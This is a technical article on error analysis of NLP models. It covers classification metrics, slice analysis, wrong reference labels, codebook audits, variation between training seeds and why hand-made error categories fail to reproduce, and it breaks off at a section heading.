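# Error analysis of NLP models: the tools, and how to make a diagnosis reproducible and testable

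## Text classifiers, their scores and the practice of error analysis

In natural language processing (NLP), error analysis means finding out when, how and why a language model or text classifier fails. It usually starts after someone has scored the model on examples with known answers and wants to know what the wrong answers have in common.

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one class from a fixed list. Spam filters do this with email, and other classifiers identify a document's language or topic. Many classifiers also return a probability for each class. Developers mostly build them by supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from texts that people have already labelled, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, part of their NLP textbook. A developer can also prompt a large language model to pick the class. The difference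 matters little for error analysis, because someone has to check the labels in both cases.

The running example is a company that uses a classifier to label customer messages as negative, neutral or positive, so that its staff can answer complaints first. The classifier should label "My parcel came two weeks late in a crushed box" as negative.

### Scoring against reference labels

To score the classifier, the company needs an evaluation set, which is a set of messages that people have labelled by hand. The label that counts as correct for a message is its reference label, which many authors call the "gold label". Suppose the set holds 1,000 messages. The table below, called a confusion matrix, compares the classifier's output with the reference labels, using invented figures.

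| Classifier's output | Reference: negative | Reference: neutral | Reference: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Neutral | 20 | 140 | 40 | 200 |
| Positive | 40 | 50 | 660 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 700 | 1,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all answers: (40 + 140 + 660) / 1,000, or 0.84.

Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time. Precision is the share of the classifier's "negative" predictions that are right, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the truly negative messages that the classifier finds, here 40 of 100, or 0.40. So a message that the classifier labels negative usually is negative, but the classifier misses 60 of the 100 negative messages and labels 40 of those 60 as positive.

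F1 combines the two figures in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the negative class that gives 0.53. The neutral class has an F1 of 0.70 and the positive class 0.91.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that answers "not about pie" every time is 99.99% accurate but has a recall of zero. In the customer-message example, a program that answered "positive" to everything would score 0.70.

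An aggregate score is one number, such as accuracy, that summarises performance over a whole evaluation set. To avoid the bias towards common classes, people often choose macro F1, the plain average of the class F1 scores, which is 0.71 here. Weighted F1 averages the same three scores in proportion to the number of reference examples in each class, and is 0.83. The two figures differ by 12 points on the same predictions because macro F1 gives the 100 complaints as much weight as the 700 positive messages.

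*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes an additional error, and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy. According to the scikit-learn documentation for `precision_recall_fscore_support`, weighting can also produce an F-score that is not between precision and recall. This happens in the table above, where weighted precision is 0.836, weighted recall is 0.840 and weighted F1 is 0.831.

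Macro F1 has a different problem because two formulas share the name. Some researchers compute F1 for each class and then average the scores. Others average precision and recall over the classes and then compute a single F1 from the two averages, which in the example gives 0.73 instead of 0.71. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. Authors seldom make clear which formula they mean. Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of NLP competitions, and found a formula for the measure in only 23.8% of them.

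The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. In the 2017 SemEval contest on the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall, the average of the class recalls. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 65.2% and 51.4% on the three classes. The fifth-placed system was the most accurate of the top eight, and its recalls all lay between 64.0% and 69.8%. Opitz argues that a user who does not know what mix of tweets to expect might reasonably prefer the fifth-placed system.

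### Extractive question answering

Researchers first demonstrated much of the tooling for error analysis on a different task, extractive question answering. The system receives a question and a passage, and must return an answer span, a stretch of words copied from the passage. The standard dataset is *SQuAD*, for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For example, one question is what causes precipitation to fall. The passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer span is "gravity".

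Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". This is strict, so researchers also report an F1 score, which here measures the word overlap between two answers rather than performance on a class. If the system answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is zero. Both of the system's words are in the reference (precision 1.0), and they cover two of its four words, not counting "the" (recall 0.5), so F1 is 0.67.

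Rajpurkar and colleagues used this pair to illustrate disagreement between people. When they scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', exact match was only 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, mostly because people differed over inessential words. Some of the errors counted in this task are therefore disagreements about where an answer begins and ends. The reference answers can also be flawed. Among 192 questions the researchers checked by hand, 6.1% had an answer they disagreed with or no unique answer.

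### What an error analysis is for

According to *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), developers analyse errors to revise a model, find bugs, decide whether to deploy it and tell others how well it works. Error analysis also helps them compare models, since two classifiers with the same accuracy may fail on different messages. For the customer-message company, revising the classifier and deploying it are separate decisions. If the classifier misses complaints because it has seen too few of them, training it on more complaints may help. If nobody can fix it in time, the company can still deploy it to count positive messages and keep people reading for complaints.

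Jurafsky and Martin point out that a developer who looks through the test data and then adjusts the system will overestimate its performance. Analysts therefore read examples from a development set and use a separate held-out set only to check a diagnosis they have already formed.

Suppose an analyst at the company reads some missed complaints and notices that many contain the word "thanks", as in "Thanks for losing my order again". The analyst suspects that the word pushes the classifier towards "positive". The analyst still needs to establish where the classifier fails, why it fails there, and whether someone else would find the same thing, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

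Counting errors on a slice can show where the classifier fails. A slice is a subset of the evaluation examples that share a stated property, in this case a negative reference label and the word "thanks" in the text. Suppose 40 of the 100 complaints are in this slice and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 75%. It also gets 30 of the other 60 complaints wrong, an error rate of 50%, so it does seem weaker on the slice than on the rest.

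It is harder to tell why the classifier fails, because several causes could produce the same count. Customers who write "thanks" in a complaint may be sarcastic, or may be complaining mildly out of politeness, and the classifier might misread either kind of message while ignoring the word itself. A diagnosis is a claim that a model fails on a certain slice, usually with a claim about the cause. It is testable if it makes a prediction that new examples or edited inputs could prove wrong. The analyst's suspicion is testable because, if the word is to blame, deleting it from the 30 misread complaints should change many of the predictions to "negative". The claim "The classifier struggles with difficult messages" is not testable unless someone can say which messages are difficult without first looking at the classifier's mistakes.

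A diagnosis is reproducible when another person, working from the written record, gets the same slice and the same figures within sampling error. With only 40 messages, a rate of 75% has a margin of roughly 13 points either way, so a colleague's finding of 68% on fresh messages is consistent with it. More data will not help, however, if the record leaves the colleague to guess whether "thank you" and "thx" count as "thanks". Reproducing the figures also does not establish the cause, because two people can select the same 40 messages, count the same 30 errors and share a mistaken belief about why they happen.

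### Agreement between two raters

Often nobody can write the property as a condition that a computer can check. To identify sarcasm, for example, a person has to read the message and judge. Researchers check whether a second person would judge the same way by having two people label the same examples independently. Suppose two analysts each read the same 100 of the classifier's 160 errors and record whether sarcasm caused each one.

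| | Analyst B: sarcasm | Analyst B: other cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: sarcasm | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Analyst A: other cause | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 75 messages of 100. Some of that agreement would arise even if they labelled at random, because both choose "other cause" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

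Chance agreement can be calculated from each analyst's totals. Analyst A answers "sarcasm" 30% of the time and analyst B 35%, so two people labelling at random at those rates would both answer "sarcasm" on 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 of the messages and both answer "other cause" on 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455. Chance agreement is therefore 0.56, and κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

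There is no firm standard for a good kappa. One popular scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but it rests on its proposers' opinion. Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If both analysts had answered "sarcasm" exactly half the time and still agreed on 75 messages, kappa would have been 0.50. Some other coefficients are weighted so that a small disagreement counts less than a large one. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that these weighted measures may suit many labelling tasks better, though they admit that the values are even harder to interpret.

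The formula also works when a classifier replaces one rater and the reference labels replace the other. For the confusion matrix above, chance agreement is 0.57, so the accuracy of 0.84 gives a kappa of 0.63.

### From early tools to three principles

Dedicated software for error analysis existed by 2011, when researchers published Blast, for machine translation, and Ameana, for languages with complex word forms. Each served a particular kind of task. Agarwal, Agarwal and Mittal (2014) wanted something general, having tired of writing throwaway scripts for every new project, and presented *An Error Analysis Tool for Natural Language Processing and Applied Machine Learning* at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. Their web page listed the examples in a table, with the reference label and each model's prediction side by side, and computed accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Users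 could combine model names with AND, OR and NOT, for instance to see only the examples that one model got right and another got wrong. A button ran McNemar's test, which uses exactly those examples to judge whether the difference between two models could be luck, and a shareable identifier let a colleague open the same session. The filter worked on which models were right, however, and not on what the text contained. Later tools for question answering, such as QSAnglyzer (2017) and QADiver (2018), added properties of the questions, but Wu and colleagues objected that users still had little or no means of defining groups of their own. In 2019 they built Errudite, an interactive tool for doing so, around three principles:

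1. Define the suspected error precisely. "Questions longer than 20 tokens" (a token is roughly a word) is a definition; "long questions" is not.
2. Measure how common the error is over the entire dataset, including the relevant examples that the model got right.
3. Test the suspected cause explicitly, by changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

The word "thanks" shows why error analysis should include the examples that the classifier got right. An analyst who reads only the 60 missed complaints finds the word in half of them but cannot tell whether it does any harm. Comparing 75% with 50% also requires the complaints that the classifier caught. None of the three principles requires fresh examples, though, and an analyst who tries enough definitions on one evaluation set will eventually find a slice that looks weak by chance.

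## What a single score leaves out

Accuracy is an average. If an analyst divides an evaluation set into slices that do not overlap and together cover every message, overall accuracy is the sum of the slice accuracies, each multiplied by the slice's share of the messages:

accuracy = Σ (messages in slice / all messages) × accuracy on slice

Suppose the customer-message company compares two classifiers on 1,000 messages. Of these, 100 contain a negation such as "not" or "never", and the other 900 do not.

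| | Plain (900) | Negated (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 864 right (96.0%) | 40 right (40.0%) | 904 right (90.4%) |
| Model B | 814 right (90.4%) | 90 right (90.0%) | 904 right (90.4%) |

The sum for model A is 0.9 × 96.0 + 0.1 × 40.0 = 90.4, the same as for model B. Yet model A misclassifies most messages like "This is not what I ordered", while model B classifies them about as accurately as other messages. On plain messages, model B makes 86 errors and model A makes 36.

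Because there are nine plain messages for every negated one, a gain of one point on the plain messages cancels a loss of nine points on the negated ones. The tie also depends on that ratio. If a faulty product pushed the share of negated messages to 30% and the slice accuracies stayed the same, model A would score 79.2% and model B 90.3%. At 5%, model A would lead by 93.2% to 90.4%.

Weighted F1 works the same way, with classes in place of slices. Suppose the company adds a fourth class for messages that report a dangerous product, and 20 of the 1,000 messages belong to it, giving it a weight of 0.02. If the classifier stopped predicting that class, its F1 would fall from 0.80 to zero, but weighted F1 would drop by only 0.016, plus small losses in the classes that received those messages instead. Macro F1 would drop by at least 0.20, because each of the four classes counts for a quarter.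 With twelve classes, though, each would count for only a twelfth.

One remedy is to check each slice of the data separately. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, used GPT-5 to pick out evaluative uses of the verb "consider", as in "They consider him intelligent", from two centuries of American texts. They report an accuracy above 98%, checked on samples from each of twenty decades and five genres. Such a check can reveal that a model works on modern prose but not on prose from the 1820s.

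### Errors that are not the model's

Slice figures locate the errors, but an error here is only a mismatch between the model's output and the reference label, which can have at least three sources. If the classifier labels "Thanks for losing my order again" as positive, the model is wrong. If it labels "When will my refund arrive?" as negative and the reference label is neutral, the labelling rules may be at fault, perhaps because they never explain whether asking for a refund counts as complaining. If an annotator clicked "negative" by mistake on "Arrived early, works perfectly", a classifier that correctly answers "positive" is still marked wrong.

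Each of these mismatches lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on 1,000 messages, but they need different fixes. More training may fix the misread sarcasm. The refund question needs a clearer rule, and the misclicked label needs correcting. Training the classifier to match that label would make the classifier worse.

Wrong labels and faulty questions can account for a large part of the apparent errors, especially when models are good. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One arithmetic problem includes the statement that there are 14 bags of cookies, but its reference answer for the number of bags is 2. A reading-comprehension set included the question "What isn't the gender income inequality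 in Bahrain?" For most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from wrong labels or faulty questions. The true share of defective questions is probably higher than the inspection found, because a question with a wrong label was not inspected if every model gave the same wrong answer as the label.

The cleaned benchmarks also exposed real failures. When a question asked for the second of two events, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Anyone who had attributed the last few percent of errors to bad labels would have missed this.

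A wrong label can hide a model's error or make a correct answer count as one. In RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned pages for models to sort by document type, about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with 1.2% of the labels. If the test labels are wrong at the same rate as the whole dataset, the model must be reproducing almost nine in ten of the wrong ones. Memorization may be part of the reason, since 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

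Wrong labels can be hard to distinguish from unclear labeling rules. In word sense disambiguation, a model chooses the dictionary sense that fits a word in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review the suspicious items in a standard test set. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no answer. The best models then scored about 95%, but the lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items. When the researchers merged closely related senses, the lexicographers agreed more and the models' accuracy rose. Some of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from dictionary distinctions that are too fine for anyone to apply consistently.

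### Auditing a codebook

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding which explanation fits. Tai and Li wrote it for social scientists who use a large language model to label documents in bulk according to a codebook, the written definitions and rules by which annotators assign labels. They tried it on two published codebooks. The BFRS codebook has twelve event types for short news reports of political violence in Pakistan, including a fallback class called Other. The credit-claiming codebook has four classes for politicians' statements about European Council summits: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and a fallback class called Descriptive. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled the documents without training on either task. For BFRS, Tai and Li diagnosed the errors on 573 documents and held out another 1,045.

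The first step is to screen the classes by calculating precision, recall and F1 for each one and using a bootstrap to judge how far chance could have moved the scores. A program draws 573 documents at random from the set of 573, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The class with the lowest F1 goes forward for review if the interval for its gap to the next-lowest class lies above zero. This was the class "Other", whose F1 of 0.404 was 0.194 below the next class, with an interval for the gap from 0.010 to 0.367. The class with the largest difference between precision and recall also goes forward if the interval for that difference excludes zero. This was government attacks on civilians, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46.

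The confusion matrix shows which labels the model gave to the documents in each reference category. Llama correctly labelled only 42% of the cases whose reference label was Other, and it labelled 30% of them as Assassination. It also labelled 24% of the government attacks on civilians as government attacks on non-state combatants.

**Finding the source.** For each pattern a reviewer reads five affected documents, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear, next to the codebook entries, the reference labels and the model's answers. The reviewer then assigns one of four sources:

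| What the reviewer finds | Source | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Record it and leave the codebook alone |
| The rule clearly supports the model's answer, or similar documents have conflicting labels | Reference label | Record it and leave the codebook alone |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would settle the case | Codebook defect | Revise the entry |
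| Only a new criterion, absent from the codebook, would settle the case | Substantive question | Refer it to experts in the subject |

A pattern leads to a revision only if the same faulty clause appears in most of the documents reviewed. Two BFRS entries met this condition. The entry for Other applied to any event that "does not fit into the other categories" and gave few positive grounds for choosing it. The entry for Assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, whether or not someone had singled out the victim.

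The low recall on government attacks on civilians had a different cause. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts or suspected militants' houses had opposite reference labels. Tai and Li print six such reports, three with each label. Llama gave all six the same label, so three counted as errors. Rewording the codebook to raise recall would have meant fitting it to inconsistent labels, and they left the entry unchanged.

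Tai and Li changed one codebook entry at a time to keep the effects separate. The new entry for Other applies when the report says too little about the perpetrator and the target, or when the event belongs to no other class. The new entry for Assassination requires some sign that the killer chose the victim deliberately. When Tai and Li also reran the original codebook with codes in place of the class names, the F1 for Other fell from 0.404 to 0.235. The name had been helping the model, so they kept it.

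On the 1,045 new held-out documents, the F1 for Other rose from 0.429 to 0.535, and the interval for the gain was 0.031 to 0.185. Riot rose from 0.725 to 0.771, although nobody had edited its entry, because the model now misclassified fewer riots as Other. Weighted F1 went from 0.722 to 0.727, a change that could easily be due to chance. The change was small partly because Other made up less than a tenth of the documents, so its gain added only about 0.01 to the weighted score. Scores also fell for some of the remaining classes. Recall on government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26, though the labels are so inconsistent that it is hard to know whether the model got worse.

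When labelling statements with the credit-claiming codebook, Llama overused the Descriptive category. Its recall was 0.82, but its precision was 0.59 because 29 of the 70 statements it labelled Descriptive had another reference label. The codebook was inconsistent about statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something. One passage classed them as descriptive, while another allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. Under the revised rule, such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On 321 held-out statements, F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for sharing credit and from 0.709 to 0.748 for claiming it, but fell from 0.623 to 0.605 for Descriptive.

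Tai and Li then repeated the work with a second model, Gemma-4-31B. The table gives the change in held-out F1 that each revision produced.

| Revision | Class | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS: Other and Assassination | Other | +0.106 | +0.052 |
| | Riot | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| Credit-claiming: Descriptive | Sharing credit | +0.064 | −0.006 |
| | Claiming credit | +0.038 | −0.003 |
| Credit-claiming: sharing credit, written for Gemma's errors | Sharing credit | −0.029 | +0.044 |
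| | Claiming credit | −0.054 | +0.022 |

The BFRS repairs helped both models, but the credit-claiming repairs helped only the model whose errors had prompted them. The one written for Gemma worsened Llama's results. It was an instruction to annotators to treat jointly claimed success as shared credit, and it corrected a recurring error that Gemma made and Llama did not. Such a diagnosis applies to a particular combination of codebook and model, so a team that changes models has to check it again.

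Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 shows that the model reproduces the reference labels better, but not whether the new rule captures the concept better. The attribution step also depends on one person's reading of five to ten documents, and they do not report whether a second reviewer would have sorted the cases the same way.

### Equal scores from different training runs

A diagnosis can depend on which training run produced the model being tested. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the examples, which developers control with a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed can end with nearly the same score and still behave very differently on a slice of the data.

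The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which trained BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. The paper also tested them on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

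Scores on other slices hardly varied between runs. On passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers", no run scored above 4%. An analyst with a single run could have reported both weaknesses with equal confidence, but only the weakness on passives held for all 100 models. The MNLI score barely reflects either weakness, because sentences of this kind are too rare in MNLI to affect the average much.

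Models with equal scores can also give different answers on the ordinary test set. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed close to 85% from run to run, yet two runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use the term predictive multiplicity for disagreement about individual cases among equally accurate models.

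Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern in newer models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of a small language model, Pythia 410M, that differed only in the random seed. They measured how often each version preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The overall rate varied by 3.94 points, while the rate for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. Some of this difference is expected because a percentage based on fewer sentences moves more when a few answers change.

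In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained one speech-recognition model with six seeds on 460 hours of recordings. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection, where the run that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. When the researchers enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval around one run's estimate of the gap between accents became nine times narrower, but the spread between runs barely changed, so slice size cannot explain that spread. More test data makes the measurement of one run more precise but gives no information about the other runs. The seed mattered much less when the model was trained on 960 hours of more varied recordings.

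*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on a range of grammatical tests and found most results stable. Accuracy tended to be low on the few phenomena where the runs disagreed more. When runs diverge, their average can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), small models learned to add and were then tested on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, so the mean could be a score that hardly any run came near.

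The number of training runs an analysis needs depends on the claim. A company that deploys one classifier needs to know how that classifier fails, so one run is enough, though it should repeat the analysis whenever it retrains. A researcher who claims that a training method produces a certain weakness needs several runs.

### The case for aggregate scores

Aggregate scores are better than slice figures for some purposes. If the evaluation set has the same mix of messages as the company receives, accuracy can be used to estimate the share of incoming messages that staff will have to correct. Accuracy also requires only the reference labels, so a developer can compare twenty candidate models in an afternoon and save the detailed analysis for the best two or three.

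Aggregates also have less sampling noise. Model A's accuracy of 90.4% on 1,000 messages has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, while its 40% accuracy on the 100 negated messages has a margin of almost 10. In the BFRS audit, the interval for the change in weighted F1 was 0.031 wide, and the one for the Other class was 0.154 wide. A developer who looked only at small classes would often mistake random variation for improvement.

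An aggregate score agreed on beforehand is also harder to cherry-pick. With dozens of slices to choose from, a developer can usually find one on which the favoured model wins. Researchers can guard against this by committing to specific slices and measures before they see any results, as Ginjala and colleagues did with their main demographic comparison.

Rankings can also stay mostly the same when many labels are wrong, because wrong labels often lower every model's score. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined an image benchmark built from pictures that earlier models had failed on. Accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on one sample. The old and new rankings still had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept their order.

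This does not hold everywhere. In text-to-SQL, where systems turn questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction. Random variation in training can also change a ranking. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) put the sampling error at ±3.4 points and found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Rankings are less reliable when the models' scores are close. On RVL-CDIP, successive versions of the LayoutLM model differ by 0.19 to 0.82 points, while each defect the audit measured shifts accuracy by several points.

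## Labelling errors by hand, and why the categories fail to reproduce

Most error analyses begin with an analyst reading a sample of wrong answers next to their inputs and reference labels. The analyst then invents categories for what went wrong and counts the errors in each. An error category is a named kind or cause of failure, such as "sarcasm" or "wrong date".

Analysts can derive error categories from a theory of language, adapt a published list, or group the errors at hand and name the groups, according to *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021). For *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a long-running evaluation of language models, the researchers grouped errors from several models and arrived at five categories: missing subject knowledge, misunderstanding the question, faulty reasoning, factual inaccuracy and wrong format.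 They gave each category a definition and decision rules.

Some analyses are less formal. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on exam questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. Its two main authors picked representative wrong answers and discussed the likely causes together. This can suggest causes, but it produces no counts for a second person to check.

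Suppose an analyst at the customer-message company reads 50 of the several thousand errors the classifier made last year and attributes 15 of them to sarcasm. The claim that sarcasm causes 30% of the errors depends on which 50 messages the analyst drew and on what the analyst counts as sarcasm. It also leaves out every message the classifier got right.

### How many errors to read

Wu and colleagues looked up the sample sizes of error analyses in ten papers, mostly on question answering. Four papers examined 50 errors, one examined 55, four examined 100 and one examined 200, for a mean of 85.5. The samples often covered less than 5% of the model's errors.

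If the analyst draws the errors at random, the usual formula for a proportion gives the uncertainty. For a category with a share p among n errors, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 15 of 50 errors involve sarcasm, p is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.065, which gives a margin of about 13 percentage points. The true share of sarcasm could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. Small samples can also miss rare categories.

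| Errors read | Margin for a category at 30% | Chance of seeing no example of a category at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | 36% |
| 100 | ±9.0 points | 13% |
| 200 | ±6.4 points | 2% |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | under 0.1% |

The margin depends almost entirely on how many errors the analyst reads, rather than on their share of the total. Reading fifty errors out of 1,000 gives a margin of 12.4 points, and reading fifty out of a million gives 12.7. Reading under 5% of the errors is therefore a problem only when the sample is small.

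Comparisons between models need even larger samples. If sarcasm accounts for 15 of 50 errors by one classifier and 10 of 50 by another, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 17 points. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises experts to usually inspect at least 500 items when estimating the share of wrong labels in a dataset, and the same arithmetic applies to estimating the share of model errors in a category.

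*Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) used a language model to sort errors on maths problems into six types, from an initial pool of 18,887 wrong answers. The researchers reviewed 50 at random and judged the labels largely accurate. Even if a spot check of 50 labels finds no mistakes, up to about 6% of the rest could still be wrong.

These margins don't hold if the analyst picks the errors in some other way. In *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets* (2022), annotators examined the 15 worst-rated texts for each combination of system and dataset. This finds errors efficiently, but the category shares then describe the worst texts and may not hold for the rest.

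### What the correct answers add

A category can contain most of the errors without indicating a weakness in the model. Suppose the company's analyst notices that 60% of the misclassified messages mention a delivery. The table adds the messages that the classifier got right. Its figures are invented and cover the 1,000 messages in the evaluation set.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
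| Mentions a delivery | 96 | 504 | 600 | 16% |
| Does not | 64 | 336 | 400 | 16% |
| All messages | 160 | 840 | 1,000 | 16% |

Deliveries are common among the errors because they are common in the company's mail. The classifier does equally well on messages about deliveries and on other messages, but an analyst who read only the 160 errors might think it does worse on deliveries and spend a month trying to fix that.

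The general relation is

share among errors / share among all examples = error rate with the feature / overall error rate

For deliveries, both sides equal 1. For "thanks" in the earlier complaints, they equal 1.25 (50% / 40% on the left, 75% / 60% on the right). A hand count gives only the share among errors, which the analyst must divide by the share among all examples to measure weakness.

Experienced researchers make this mistake as well. Wu and colleagues ran a user study in which ten experts analysed BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2016, on *SQuAD*. Four of them independently suggested that distractors cause the model to answer wrongly. A distractor is another name, date or number in the passage of the same type as the right answer. The errors seem to support this, since in 192 of them (5.7%) BiDAF chose a wrong item of the right type. But BiDAF's exact match was 80% on all questions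 whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and 79% on those where the passage contained a distractor. The experts who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after comparing such groups. Distractors may still cause some of the 192 errors, which an analyst can test by editing the passages.

### Ten experts and one description

In the same study, Wu and colleagues tested whether experts could reproduce a published error analysis. The ten participants were four NLP graduate students and six researchers or engineers in industry. All had built at least one question-answering model, and the average was three.

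The analysis came from the paper that introduced BiDAF, in which Seo and colleagues (2016) sorted 50 of the model's errors into categories by hand. The participants read the relevant section and then tried to extend the categories to the whole validation set, using Errudite's query language to select the errors in each category.

The participants began by rating queries that Wu and colleagues had already written for two categories, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how well they matched the original descriptions. The query for preprocessing errors averaged 4.3. The query for "paraphrase" errors averaged only 3.1, and six participants disagreed with the example that Seo and colleagues had printed. Some thought the category meant that the question and the relevant sentence say the same thing in very different words, while others thought it meant that the model's answer was a paraphrase of the right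 one.

The participants then wrote their own queries for two more categories. "Multi-sentence" errors made up 13.5% of BiDAF's errors on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points between participants. The participants knew this category was vague and rated their confidence at 2.8 out of 5.

"Imprecise answer boundaries" covers answers that are roughly right but start or stop in the wrong place. The groups that participants produced for it ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors, with a mean of 30.9%, even though the category looked much easier and their average confidence that they had captured it was 4.8. Two of their definitions appear below, with two invented answers that show how the definitions differ.

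| | One expert | Another expert |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The answer is off by at most two words at each end | Not an exact match, but F1 is above 0.7 |
| Share of BiDAF's errors | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| "under gravity" instead of "gravity" | Included: one word too many | Excluded: F1 is 0.67 |
| The first seven words of a ten-word answer | Excluded: three words short | Included: F1 is 0.82 |

Both definitions are reasonable readings of "imprecise boundaries". The first is lenient with short answers and the second with long ones. The two experts also disagreed about whether the answer's position in the passage mattered or only its text.

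Sampling error cannot explain the spread, because everyone worked on the same predictions for the same questions. A sample of 5,000 errors instead of 50 would only have given Seo and colleagues a more precise count of a category that other people define differently. The experts' confidence was not a reliable sign of agreement, since it was highest for a category on which they differed widely.

The study had only ten participants, and translating a category into a query may lose some of the judgment a human reader would apply. Two people labelling by hand might agree on obvious cases without being able to state a rule. But they would still have to decide how to treat "under gravity", and their final counts would not show how they had decided.

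### Errors that fit two categories

An error can fit more than one category even when the categories are clearly defined. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a sports report which states that player A scored 2 points, when player A scored 1 and player B scored 2. Changing either the number or the name would correct the sentence. Analysts can mark both categories, count half an error in each, report ambiguous cases separately, or agree on an order of preference, such as names before numbers. Any of these methods is acceptable as long as the written rules specify which one the analysts used.

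The problem is worse when a category names something that happened inside the model. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend describing what is wrong with the output, because the output alone doesn't reliably show how the error came about. *LLMEval-Fair*, for instance, defines an error as faulty reasoning if the model had the relevant knowledge but drew an invalid conclusion, and as a knowledge gap if it lacked the knowledge. An annotator who sees only a wrong answer may have to guess which category applies.

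### Trained coders and outsiders

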